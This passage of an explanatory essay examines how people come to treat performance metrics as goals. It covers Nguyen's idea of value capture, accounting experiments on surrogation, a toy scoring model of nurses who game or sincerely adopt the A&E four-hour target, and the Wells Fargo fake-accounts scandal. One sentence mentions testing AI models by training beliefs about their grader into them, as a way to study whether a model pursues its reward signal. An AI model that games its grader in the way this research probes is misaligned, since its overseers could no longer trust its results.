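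Deci and three colleagues tested what moves people along the scale in an experiment published in 1994. They gave volunteers a dull task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a computer screen. Some volunteers heard a reason for doing it, some heard the experimenter acknowledge that it was boring, and some received instructions that stressed choice over pressure. The researchers then left each person alone to see whether they would carry on. People who had received more of these kinds of support carried on longer. Those who persisted after receiving little support did not tend to feel freer or value the task more, which the researchers interpreted as introjection.

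The experiment lasted minutes and used a task that nobody had strong views about, so it is only a rough guide to hospitals. But it suggests that a considerate manager who explains a target well will produce more wholehearted commitment than one who makes threats. That commitment is good for patients when the target suits the case, but it may make it harder for a nurse to put the target aside when it doesn't.

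Deci and Ryan consider integration the healthiest form of internalisation, but a captured person can look integrated. Nguyen says that captured people may be energetic, wholehearted and free of inner conflict, like a capitalist who cares only about money. Ellen could reach that consistency either by finding a place for the target among her other values, which is integration, or by no longer consulting those values, which is capture.

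### The cost of a borrowed value

Nguyen compares value capture to outsourcing. Ellen quickly gets a ready-made goal, a system for measuring it, and justifications that other people accept, but she gives up working out for herself what good care means in her own hospital. Nguyen claims that people see the benefits of this trade more easily than the drawbacks, though he does not claim that it is always a bad one.

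To explain the harm, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their lives go while they pursue it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of climbing harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and came home from his trips restored. His earlier dread was evidence that the old goal did not suit him. Someone captured by a metric may have the same feelings but does not revise the goal in response.

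This argument fits hobbies better than hospital work. Nguyen's preference for elegant climbs harms nobody, but patients would not want every nurse to define good care to suit her own temperament. The part that applies to hospitals is mainly Nguyen's point about local knowledge. A nurse at the bedside knows things about her patient that a national target leaves out, and her idea of good care must be flexible enough to let her use them. Nguyen also accepts that for some large collective aims, such as raising vaccination rates, the benefits of a precise shared target can outweigh the loss.

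Someone might think it over and prefer the simpler value. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the extra push. Nguyen replies that consent does not restore what the metric leaves out. He compares it to agreeing to a software licence, which can only be accepted whole or refused. For this reason he does not rest his case on autonomy, and he remains undecided about whether capture violates it. His reply is convincing about someone who agreed once and never reconsidered. Someone who regularly checks the number against her fuller values, and keeps it because it serves them, is using a proxy under control, which he never objected to. The difficult case is a manager who sincerely asks every January whether the four-hour target is good for patients, but answers by looking up the four-hour percentage, which cannot give her a reason to change her mind.

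Nguyen doubts that choosing better metrics can solve the problem, because large organisations need measures that thousands of people can apply in the same way, and such measures leave out whatever requires local judgment. Letting staff set their own targets helps only partly. When he and his colleagues campaigned for their university's humanities departments, they agreed to push for 5% more posts and a more diverse faculty. He also wanted to push for creativity in new appointments, but it never became a target because they had no way to track it over the years.

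### Games, institutions and managers

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) starts from a puzzle this argument raises, which is why people love games when the points are as crude as any hospital target. In *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a Tanner Humanities Center podcast about the book, he explains that players can stop, switch to another game or change the rules, whereas a student cannot opt out of her grade average. He also separates a game's goal from its purpose. When friends play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. They try hard to win during the evening, and afterwards they can judge it by whether they enjoyed themselves.

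Games show that people can quickly adopt an arbitrary goal and can usually drop it again. If that is right, people can sincerely adopt a metric without first spending years conforming to it, but we still need to explain why some of them keep the goal when they go home. Part of the answer is that some people can't leave. This explains why students put up with grades, but John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits at any time. Nguyen's points about clarity and easy justification explain their case better.

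The book also offers Nguyen's own career as an example. As 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everybody around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession. His boredom eventually led him to drop the metrics and follow his curiosity, the kind of change Millgram says such feelings should prompt, though it took about ten years. Other people may need less time. On the podcast, Nguyen mentions emails from readers, including a medical school administrator who had been proud of the metrics they imposed and now felt uneasy about them. People who write to an author are not a typical sample, but the message suggests that an argument can sometimes weaken a person's attachment to a metric.

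In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, Michael Schrage argues that such critics blame the wrong thing, and that organisations harm themselves by valuing metrics too little. In his view, managers fall back on stock indicators from which they learn nothing, instead of choosing measures carefully and revising them as better data arrive. "Leadership, not measurement, is the problem," he writes, and he cites Google, Amazon, Netflix and Alibaba as companies that concentrate relentlessly on their indicators and succeed.

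Successful companies' devotion to metrics doesn't settle the matter, since failed companies may have been just as devoted to theirs. Schrage is right that managers have a lot of influence, including over whether anyone asks what a metric is for. A manager who keeps asking is exercising the reflective control that Nguyen recommends, so Schrage and Nguyen partly agree, but they disagree about whether good management is enough. The committee behind the Human Development Index explained at length what its number left out, as a careful leader should, and governments fixated on the number anyway. Schrage's article includes a warning from Alibaba's chief executive, Daniel Zhang, that the company would be finished if its people lived for their indicators. Schrage considers such fears misplaced, but Zhang evidently thought that a company could rely heavily on metrics and still need to stop its staff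 from adopting them as goals.

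## Do people in experiments mistake the measure for the thing measured?

Interviews can show that people chase a metric, but rarely whether they have confused it with its purpose. In an experiment, researchers can decide what participants earn, arrange for the measure and the purpose to favour different choices, and then take the money away to see whether participants still follow the measure. Accounting researchers who study this confusion, called surrogation, have run several such experiments.

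### From surrogates to surrogation

The word goes back to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri. In a 1975 passage that Akinyele quotes in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019), Ijiri used "surrogate" for anything that people use to convey the state of something else. A company's profit figure, for example, is a surrogate for how the business is doing. Ijiri thought such figures had "no utility in themselves" beyond what they represent. Using a surrogate becomes a problem only when someone takes the figure for the goal. Anna, the nurse who treats her four-hour screen as a guide, uses one all day without making that mistake.

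*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named this mistake surrogation. A company may translate a strategy, such as keeping customers satisfied, into performance measures, such as a customer survey score. Managers surrogate when they "fail to fully appreciate" that the measures only represent the strategy, and act as though the measures were the strategy.

This definition has two parts, a failure of understanding and a way of acting. Ben, who believes that a patient who leaves on time has had good care, fits both. Dan, who wants his bonus, acts as though the number were the goal but knows that it isn't. Carol sincerely wants the column green, but she also understands the difference, so she does not surrogate in the full sense. An experimenter usually sees only what people choose and has to infer what they have understood.

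Researchers do not always keep the two parts separate. Akinyele describes lecturers whose university judges their teaching by student evaluations, and who give higher grades towards the end of the semester to get better evaluations. Akinyele says these lecturers have surrogated the evaluations for effective teaching, but they presumably know that raising grades does not teach students anything. Akinyele also allows that managers may surrogate consciously because they care only about their own metrics, which would make Dan a surrogator too.

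### Answering an easier question

Choi and colleagues use attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, to explain surrogation. In attribute substitution, someone who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town who wants to know whether a restaurant serves good food might see that every table is full and believe he has judged the food.

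The switch happens when three conditions hold. First, the person must want to know something that is hard to find out, as when Ben wonders whether a confused elderly man has had good care. Second, something else must come to mind easily, such as a row that is still green after three hours and fifty minutes. Third, the person must fail to reject the easy answer. Anna does reject it, because she remembers that the same green row only tracks time.

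Surrogation differs from the restaurant case because somebody deliberately chose the stand-in. Nobody told the visitor that full tables mean good food, but the hospital has more or less told Ben that the four-hour percentage represents good care, so he has less reason to be suspicious of it.

A person can substitute one question for another in seconds, so a new recruit could surrogate, or treat a measure as the goal itself, on her first day. Researchers can also test this explanation. If it is right, anything that makes one measure more conspicuous, such as a bonus, should increase surrogation. Using several measures should reduce it, because they can conflict and leave no single easy answer. People who stop to think should do it less.

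### While the bonus is on offer

Akinyele tested the effect of a bonus on 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They stood in for managers, and more than half had over ten years of work experience. Each played the general manager of a fictional water treatment plant who wanted to cut costs by changing the chemicals. A consultant had proposed nine alternatives, all of which kept the number of microorganisms within the acceptable range, but participants read that poorer water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or in bad health. They saw how much each alternative would save and how much it would lower water quality. Akinyele counted a choice further up the list as more surrogation.

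Everybody received $2.50 for taking part. Half the participants also received a fixed $5, and the other half received a bonus of 20% of whatever the plant saved, converted from a play currency. The fixed-pay group's average choice was alternative 4.56, and the bonus group's was 6.98. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 2.4 in both groups, so the gap was about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

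Pay can explain this result even if no participant confused the measure with the goal. The bonus group earned real dollars for saving imaginary money, and their choice affected no one's actual drinking water. A participant could understand exactly what the cheaper chemicals would do to Sparky City and still choose them for the bonus. Because the bonus was still in force when participants chose, the experiment cannot separate surrogation from a sensible response to pay.

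The fixed-pay group is also an awkward benchmark because its choices resemble random ones. Picking among the nine alternatives at random would give an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.58. The fixed-pay group's average was 4.56, with a standard deviation of 2.47. These participants earned the same $5 whatever they chose, and a group that barely read the case could have produced similar figures. They may instead have thought hard about how much risk a town should accept and come to different conclusions.

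Akinyele also varied the culture of the organisation. Half the participants read that the city council was controlling and rigid, and wanted the largest possible savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, provided the water stayed within the acceptable range. The others read that the council was flexible and took warnings into account. Participants' answers to later questions show that they noticed the description, but it made little difference to their choices. The average was 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). Culture did not change the effect of the bonus either.

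With about 40 people under each council, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results are compatible with a true difference of about one and a half alternatives in the direction Akinyele expected, or half an alternative in the other direction. Akinyele suggests that participants may have concentrated on their immediate pay. They had to answer a question about it correctly before they could read the case. Reading a few sentences about a council is also a poor substitute for working for years in an office like those Merton described.

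In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Attribute substitution predicts this result, but so does self-interest.

Suppose a hotel wants contented guests. Its manager can spend her budget on free drinks for guests who fill in the survey, which would raise the survey score by ten points and bring nobody back. Or she can spend it on quieter rooms, which would raise the score by four points and produce eight repeat bookings. If she earns $10 for each survey point, the drinks are worth $100 to her and the rooms $40. If she earns $5 for each survey point and $5 for each repeat booking, the figures become

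drinks: (10 × $5) + (0 × $5) = $50

rooms: (4 × $5) + (8 × $5) = $60.

She switches to the rooms, which are better for the guests, but she understood what guests wanted all along. Someone who saw only her two decisions might conclude that the second measure had stopped her from mistaking the measure for the thing measured.

### After the bonus has gone

To rule out a manager who favours the measure only for the money, researchers have to stop paying for the measure before they observe the choice that matters. In the 2012 experiments, participants still tended to favour the measure when they no longer earned anything by it, and also when the pay had changed so that favouring it cost them money. Someone who cared only about money would have had no reason to favour the measure in the first situation and a good reason to drop it in the second. These results are much better evidence of surrogation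 than the difference in results between one measure and several.

Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes an experiment, published in 2019, in which Jeremiah Bentley used chess to separate the two explanations. Chess players have two common ways to tell who is ahead. The material count compares the pieces each side has left and ignores where they stand. The engine score, which a chess program calculates, also accounts for position and is a better guide to who is winning. Players use the material count more often because it is much easier to work out.

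Bentley gave experienced chess players ten boards at a time, with the material count for each, and asked them to bet on whether white or black would win. On some boards, one side was ahead almost entirely because it had more pieces. On others, the lead came almost entirely from position. In one pair of games, for example, the engine scores were 4.34 and 4.36 but the material counts were 4 and 0. A good player should bet about the same on both games. Bentley therefore calculated each group's bias towards the measure as

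bias = average bet on material boards − average bet on positional boards.

The players first bet for themselves, then for a boss, who compared four players at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw their bets and the material counts, but never the boards, the engine scores or the results. Finally, the players bet for themselves again. Everybody wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. One group knew the boss would read these explanations, and the other knew the boss would not.

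Players who could not explain themselves to the boss became more biased towards material while the boss was judging them. This was quite sensible, since a boss who could see only material would think a large bet on an even board foolish. But after the boss had gone and only the payout mattered, their bias did not return to its earlier level, even though it could only cost them money. Players whose explanations reached the boss bet much the same before, during and after the boss's judging.

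The comparison between the groups rules out some other explanations. Both groups had looked at the same number of boards, so the difference can't be explained by tired players relying more on the material count. Both groups also wrote, so it can't be explained by writing about a bet changing how people think about it. Habit is harder to rule out. A player who has focused mainly on material for ten boards might keep doing so without having changed her mind about what wins chess games.

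Bentley attributes the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't match their beliefs. A player who has bet on material to please the boss can remove the mismatch by deciding that material really matters that much. Bentley found a larger effect among people who strongly prefer consistency, which this explanation predicts and which is harder to explain by habit.

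If Bentley is right, people who game a metric cynically can come to adopt it sincerely. Dan might start moving patients early to protect his bonus and gradually persuade himself that they are better off elsewhere. He would then be like Ben. He would probably find this harder if he only typed in false departure times, because he would know the patients were still in their beds. Strategic Finance distinguishes between distorting a report and distorting the work itself, and Bentley's players distorted the work.

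### A measure without a bonus

Nguyen's travellers earned nothing for their steps, which suggests that people may not need a bonus to fixate on a number. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) found in *Surrogation fundamentals* that simply giving people a measure could produce surrogation, even when their pay did not depend on it. People still favoured the measure after learning that it would count the same as the other measures in deciding their pay.

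This design goes further than taking a bonus away because it never offered a special reward for chasing the measure, so no one had a habit of chasing it for money. Dan would have ignored the measure. The result also supports Ridgway's remark about measures that managers introduce only to gather information.

People can learn from the existence of a measure without mistaking it for what it measures. If a hotel counts complaints about noise but not about food, a new manager could reasonably conclude that the owners worry more about noise. A participant in an experiment may likewise assume that the researchers gave her a number because they expected her to use it. She might also think she can learn more from a precise figure than from a vague statement of strategy, and in many cases she'd be right. To show that she is making a mistake, the experimenter needs a case where the measure clearly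 misleads and the participant has the information to see this, as Bentley's chess players did with the whole board in view.

Austin's prudent employees would also distrust any promise about how managers will use a figure. This distrust matters less in an experiment than in an office, because participants have no career with the imaginary company and little to fear from its future managers.

### Quick and slow answers

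Attribute substitution depends on a measure coming to mind more easily than the strategy behind it. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for signs of this in the brain. They scanned people considering phrases about measures and strategic objectives, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The difference in activity between the two resembled the difference between concrete words, such as "table", and abstract ones, such as "justice". Regions that respond more strongly to concrete words also responded more strongly to measures.

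This supports the first two conditions for attribute substitution, though most people would have expected a survey score to be less abstract than customer satisfaction. It does not show that anyone confuses the two. Anna presumably also finds "four hours" more concrete than "good care", yet she easily tells them apart.

The other, more informative finding is that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. This fits the third condition, since rejecting an easy answer takes effort. It is also weak evidence against the idea that the surrogators were carefully working out what would benefit them, although someone acting in their own interest could also answer quickly by following a simple rule, such as always picking the higher score.

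Black and colleagues conclude that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. The correlation is consistent with this, but conscientious people may both take longer over their answers and care more about the strategy. If so, making careless people take longer would not reduce their surrogation. A better test would be to hurry some participants, chosen at random, and give the others plenty of time.

Akinyele offers a different explanation for why people lose sight of a strategy: inattentional blindness, in which people concentrate so hard on one thing that they miss something obvious. A driver turning right, for example, may watch the red light and fail to see a pedestrian. Similarly, a manager who chases savings would never consider the quality of the water, whereas under attribute substitution she would consider whether she is managing the plant well but judge that by the savings. A reminder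 might be enough for a manager who never thought about the water, but one who answered the wrong question is more like Ben.

A participant who chose alternative seven could have been either of these people, or could have just wanted the bonus. Asking participants afterwards to recall how much their choice would lower water quality would help identify those who had missed the reduction. In Akinyele's experiment, the water quality figure appeared with the savings figure, so a participant who missed the reduction would have had to overlook a number directly in front of her.

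### From the laboratory to the workplace

Bentley's participants knew chess well, but probably few of Akinyele's had ever run a waterworks. Participants in both experiments made only a handful of decisions, whereas a hospital manager may look at the same percentage every morning for ten years. With colleagues who talk about it and a career that depends on it, she might become far more attached to it than any participant could. But hospital staff also see things that an experiment leaves out. A nurse who hurries a frightened patient can see his face, which may remind her of the purpose of her work better than any sentence about strategy. The size of the effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in a hospital, where it could be larger or smaller.

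The experiments also provide much more evidence about people like Ben than about people like Carol. A bet on white shows that a player expects white to win, but not whether she would enjoy having more pieces in a game she knew she was losing. Bentley's players still wanted to win their bets, so when they stayed biased after the boss had gone, they had probably come to overrate the material count as a sign of who would win.

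Akinyele noted in 2019 that most studies of surrogation were laboratory experiments and called for field experiments and qualitative work. Much of the later laboratory research has looked for remedies. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), for example, reports an experiment on flexible measurement systems. There is less evidence from real companies, and it is usually hard to tell from it whether employees are surrogating or responding to pressure.

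Tayler has applied the idea to the American bank Wells Fargo, whose strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. The bank measured this by cross-selling, the number of its products each customer held, and the drive to raise that number led to a scandal over accounts customers had never asked for. An employee who opens an account without the customer's knowledge can hardly believe she has built a relationship, though an executive who sees the cross-selling figure rise might believe it. Executives could therefore have mistaken the metric for the strategy while branch employees gamed it, but the scandal is evidence only of the gaming.

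Some executives seem to want their staff to surrogate, that is, to treat the measures as the strategy. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers, from middle managers to executives, and found that senior managers deliberately designed dashboards (screens of key figures) to make the managers below them do this. In a follow-up study, operational managers thought that dashboards suited to their own jobs improved their performance and the organisation's. These were the managers' own impressions, and someone who mistakes the dashboard for the strategy will think things are going well when its figures rise. Still, a company with well-chosen measures might benefit from staff who follow them without asking what they are for, at least until circumstances change.

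More recent fieldwork appears in *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, an August 2026 article in FM magazine that draws on two case studies in the medical devices industry. Managers there struggled to reconcile demands about cost, quality and service while keeping sight of the higher-level goals behind them. The researchers argue that a company's values, rituals and stories strongly influence how managers interpret its numbers. Akinyele, by contrast, found that culture made no difference, although values that people meet at work every day may affect them more than a description they read once. The competing demands may also have helped, because a manager who cannot cut costs without hurting quality has to ask which matters more, which she cannot tell from either figure.

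## How can sincere adoption be told apart from cynical gaming?

A researcher in a laboratory can stop paying people for their score on a measure and see what they do next. Hospitals and banks seldom change one thing at a time, so it helps to work out in advance which observations would distinguish someone who values the number from someone who wants the reward for it. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

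### A patient near the limit

Suppose a nurse gives each thing she could do a score, and does whatever scores highest:

score = (v × purpose served) + (m × metric met) + (r × reward for the reported metric) − 2 for a false record

The weights v, m and r stand for how much she cares about the purpose, the metric and the reward. The 2 stands for whatever discourages her from lying, such as her conscience or the risk of getting caught.

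A patient has been in A&E for almost four hours and needs another hour there. The nurse has three options:

| What the nurse does | Purpose served | Metric met | Reward for the reported metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps him and records the breach | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves him to a ward early | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps him and types in a false time | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Anna, Carol and Dan all care equally about the patient (v = 1). Anna gives no weight to anything else. Carol also values the metric (m = 8), and Dan also values the reward (r = 8). Their scores are:

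| What the nurse does | Anna | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps him and records the breach | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Moves him to a ward early | 6 | **14** | 14 |
| Keeps him and types in a false time | 8 | 8 | **16** |

Carol gets 6 + 8 = 14 for moving the patient, so she moves him. Dan gets 10 + 8 − 2 = 16 for recording a false time, so he does that. If the hospital stops rewarding the figure, Dan's scores become 10, 6 and 8, the same as Anna's, and he keeps the patient and records the breach. Carol's scores don't change, and she still moves the patient.

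But some adopters falsify records too. A fifth hypothetical nurse, Erin, gets no reward but has become attached to the percentage on the screen. Her weight of 8 applies to what the hospital reports, so her scores are 10, 14 and 16, the same as Dan's. A false record therefore doesn't prove that the person who made it is cynical.

An honest record doesn't prove that she is sincere either. If strict audits increase the penalty for lying from 2 to 5, Dan gets 13 for falsifying and 14 for moving the patient. He now moves the patient, as Carol does, and an auditor who finds accurate records might wrongly conclude that the gaming has stopped.

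Ben differs from all of them because he gets the purpose column wrong. He might think that moving the patient is worth 10 and keeping him only 6. He would then move him even though he gives no weight to the metric or the reward. (The public-management scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood sort people who face targets into four types of their own.)

### What would give each nurse away

Withdrawing the reward separates Carol from Dan in the model, and Choi and colleagues used the same idea in their experiments. It is hard to withdraw the whole reward in a real hospital. If the managers cancel a bonus but still discuss breaches every week, Dan still has a reason to avoid breaches. He may also expect the bonus to return. A nurse who carries on after the reward has gone may be acting out of habit, or out of shame, like Ellen after the flu outbreak.

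Managers could also stop watching either the percentage or just the records behind it. If nobody looks at the percentage, Dan loses his reward and keeps the patient in the department. If people still look at the percentage but nobody checks the records, lying becomes less risky, and a Dan who was moving patients under strict audits goes back to entering false times. Carol moves the patient in both cases. For this test to work, the nurses must believe that nobody is watching, but somebody still has to find out what they did, perhaps by comparing the department's departure times with the arrival times the wards recorded.

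Suppose instead that the hospital replaces the four-hour percentage with the share of patients who see a doctor within an hour. Dan switches as soon as the hospital rewards the new measure. If Carol is attached to the four-hour limit itself, she keeps chasing it. But some adopters care about hitting whatever number is official, and they would switch as fast as Dan. Ben might too, if he takes the official measure as the definition of good care. So continuing to chase the old number is better evidence of attachment than switching is of cynicism.

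Evidence that the metric no longer serves its purpose should change what Ben does, but not what Carol or Dan does. This test can miss Ben if he finds a new justification for pursuing the metric, which is easier to do if his bonus depends on it. Researchers can test AI models more directly by training beliefs about the grader into them, but a hospital can only show a nurse the evidence, and she may not believe it.

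Finally, one can compare what people say in private with what they say in public. Dan may tell the board that the department puts patients first and then joke with a friend about fixing the clock, whereas Ben would praise the target to both. However, colleagues are also an audience, so Carol may mock the target in a department where everyone else does. A person who has been caught also has reasons to choose one explanation over another, so a complaint or an email from before the trouble started is usually better evidence than an interview afterwards.

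### Mixed motives and drift

Many people presumably care a little about both the metric and the reward. Take a nurse whose attachment to the metric is m = 3 and whose interest in the reward is r = 3. Keeping the patient scores 10, moving him scores 12 and falsifying the time scores 11, so she moves him. With only her attachment to the metric, the scores would be 10, 9 and 8, and she would keep him and record the time honestly. With only her interest in the reward, they would be 10, 9 and 11, and she would falsify the time. She moves the patient only because she has both motives, so it makes no sense to ask which one is the real reason. If the hospital withdrew the reward, she would keep the patient, and an observer would probably classify her as a gamer.

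Motives also change. Suppose Dan spends five years watching the percentage and starts to care about it, so his m rises from 0 to 5. Without the reward, he would now score 10 for keeping the patient, 11 for moving him and 8 for falsifying. Withdrawing the reward would have made Dan honest in his first year, but it would no longer do so in his sixth.

Dan could also arrive at the same scores by rationalising, as Bentley's chess players seem to have done. If he convinces himself that moving the patient is worth 11 rather than 6, his scores without the reward are 10, 11 and 8, the same as if he had come to value the metric. Only evidence about the patients could distinguish the two explanations, because it would change his mind if he had rationalised his way into a false belief.

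Other rationalisations leave Dan cynical. He might tell himself that the target is unfair or that every other hospital cheats. Either excuse makes lying easier without making him think any better of the metric.

People can also move from sincere belief in a metric to cynical compliance. A new nurse may believe in a target, learn from experience that it is a poor guide to care, and keep pursuing it because she needs the job. A study that looked only at whether she pursued the target would miss this change, because she did so both before and after.

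### Wells Fargo's branches

The false accounts at Wells Fargo are a useful case because commentators disagree about the motive and investigators left an unusually full record. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler's 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business", interpreted the scandal as surrogation. According to NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the article, *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, surrogation requires the employee to accept the metric in place of the strategy, at least subconsciously. It is unclear whether the bank's employees did. CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021) quotes the article as saying that employees responded "rationally" once the bank tracked daily cross-sales, a description that fits Dan at least as well as Ben.

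Regulators first emphasised financial gain. In September 2016, Cordray said in *Prepared Remarks of Richard Cordray Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that thousands of Wells Fargo employees had acted "to enrich themselves". The CFPB's press release, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, named sales targets as well as pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, later attributed the misconduct to pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals (OCC, 2025).

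Employees under investigation also blamed pressure and rarely mentioned bonuses, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which presents the findings of lawyers for the bank's independent directors. The two explanations disagree about which reward mattered, but someone who opens a false account to keep her job is gaming the metric just as much as someone who does it for a bonus. Neither motive implies that she had adopted the metric as her goal.

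In early 2012, a Wells Fargo banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. With about 65 working days in a quarter, the extra $550 comes to roughly $2 per additional sale. That is not much to commit fraud for, although sales also counted towards promotion. Fear of dismissal is a more likely motive. In 2004, long before the scandal, an internal investigator wrote that the incentive to cheat came from employees' "fear of losing their jobs". InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear* quotes an employee who complained to head office in 2012 about the "termination ax" hanging over staff.

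The interviews with employees who had been caught are weaker evidence. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on people who had resigned or lost their jobs after an investigation, but they did not choose the files at random and looked disproportionately at managers. The directors accepted that employees' silence about bonuses might be partly self-serving. They were also investigating a bank they oversaw, and Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they had failed to get at the root causes.

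The record rules out Ben's kind of mistake for much of the misconduct. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which settled a criminal investigation in 2020, the bank admitted that staff had sold products they believed customers did not need and would not use. Employees forged signatures, and some changed customers' contact details so they would not find out about the accounts. Someone who thinks she has helped a customer has no reason to hide it from him. The OCC's *Report and Recommendation* (2022), written by an administrative law judge after 35 days of testimony, reached the same conclusion about what staff believed, but it adds less than it seems to because its wording closely follows the earlier agreement and the hearing concerned three executives, not the branch staff.

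Erin, who would falsify a record because she loves the figure, is harder to rule out. One branch manager in Wells Fargo's files had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18 and a husband with 21. The manager is very unlikely to have thought the teenager needed that many, but the number alone doesn't show whether the manager was motivated by fear, money or a love of winning. Another manager said he often created unauthorised debit cards to help his staff reach their targets. If that is true, he was acting partly out of loyalty, which the model doesn't include.

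The bank also changed its metric, and the response gives some idea of what staff wanted. To discourage empty accounts, the bank began to require a deposit, in one case $100, before a banker got credit for a sale. Some employees responded by moving customers' money into the new accounts, or by briefly putting in their own. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that bankers might have funded this way. These bankers wanted the credit, since someone who simply liked opening accounts could have ignored the new rule. They could have wanted it to protect their jobs or for its own sake.

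A regional leader in Arizona treated the quality measure similarly. She told a manager to keep branches above the requirement that 87.5% of new accounts have money in them, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%. Someone who had mistaken funded accounts for good customer relationships would have welcomed 100%. She seems to have regarded the measure as a requirement to meet while pursuing more sales.

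Some managers sound like sincere adopters. The directors heard that certain managers "lived and died by" the sales rankings, and that others made the daily scorecard their only objective. In 2007, the head of the Los Angeles branches emailed her team that she hated numbers starting with 9 and liked ones such as 105 or 110. She may have meant it, but she was trying to motivate salespeople whose results were also hers. Five years later she wrote that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good, and that she was sorry she had boasted about being first. She could have been a sincere adopter who changed her mind, or a manager who had always seen the rankings as a tool and found that they did damage.

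### Wells Fargo's executives

Harris and Tayler's reading seems more plausible for people who saw the sales figures but not the customers. Carrie Tolstedt ran the branch business, but she had not always confused sales counts with customer relationships. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, she warned that looking at one metric alone would invite "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". By 2012 her regional leaders were telling her that the goals were producing such accounts, and she still would not fundamentally change the sales model.

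Tolstedt's persistence could mean that she had become attached to the metric, that she needed it for her own position, or that she thought the profitable accounts were worth the bad ones. The Department of Justice's agreement gives some support to the second explanation. It notes that cross-sell growth affected the pay of the executive in charge of the branches, and that a colleague thought this executive was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric", which the bank had promoted to investors for years. The investigations did not obtain Tolstedt's own explanation. She declined to speak to the directors' lawyers, and InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals* reports that she refused to answer the regulator's substantive questions about the misconduct.

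Matthew Raphaelson, a head of planning at Wells Fargo, told regional leaders that it was acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one, according to many of the witnesses in the bank's investigation. Management called the bad accounts "slippage", a normal part of running shops. People who talk like this know that a new account does not always mean a customer relationship, and they have decided to accept that, though they may badly misjudge the harm.

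Stumpf is the most likely to have been sincerely mistaken. He defended the sales goals in public, and in May 2015, after Los Angeles had sued the bank, he did much the same in a private email to another executive, writing that "right will win and we are right." He added that the bank fired only about 1% of its people for gaming, and took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving well. The email reads as though he believed it, although an executive writing during a lawsuit might expect others to read his emails.

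He believed that the branches served customers well, but that is not quite the same as believing that more accounts meant better relationships. A month later, he discussed by email how pay plans based purely on sales numbers could lead people to cheat, and that summer he challenged Tolstedt to try managing without sales goals. According to InvestmentNews, he and others admitted during the regulator's investigation that the misconduct had been systemic.

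Gaming in the branches may have helped keep Stumpf mistaken. He took comfort from good customer surveys, but some employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach customers who might give a poor score. One branch manager's efforts led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. Stumpf knew this happened, because he mentioned in his email, as reassurance, that about two thirds of the dismissals for gaming were for things like changing phone numbers. Cynical staff can therefore make sincere believers of their superiors by corrupting the evidence that would have shown those superiors they were wrong.

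The cross-sell figure would not have alerted him either. It was about six products per household, and when the directors' consultants recalculated it without the empty accounts, the accounts with suspicious deposits and the possibly unauthorised credit cards, it never fell by more than 0.04. The Department of Justice's agreement describes the effect as substantial, but it refers more broadly to products that customers never used.

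Withdrawing the reward might have done more to distinguish sincere adoption from gaming, but the bank made several other changes at about the same time. When it ended its product sales goals on 1 October 2016, it also replaced Tolstedt, rewrote the pay plan around customer service and started emailing customers to confirm that they had authorised new accounts. A banker who stopped opening false accounts that autumn could have done so because she was no longer rewarded for sales, no longer feared the consequences of missing a goal, no longer had a number she cared about or was more likely to be caught. A smaller change would have been more informative, such as the pilot Tolstedt had agreed to earlier in 2016, which would have stopped rewarding staff for selling second checking accounts to existing customers. It might have shown whether staff kept pushing those accounts without the reward,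 but the bank abolished the goals before the pilot began.

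## What happened in hospitals run by waiting-time targets?

The UK's hospitals provided something closer to a proper experiment than Wells Fargo did, though by accident. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services with similar aims, but from 2001 only England published a score for each hospital and put managers' jobs at risk over it.

### Stars and sackings

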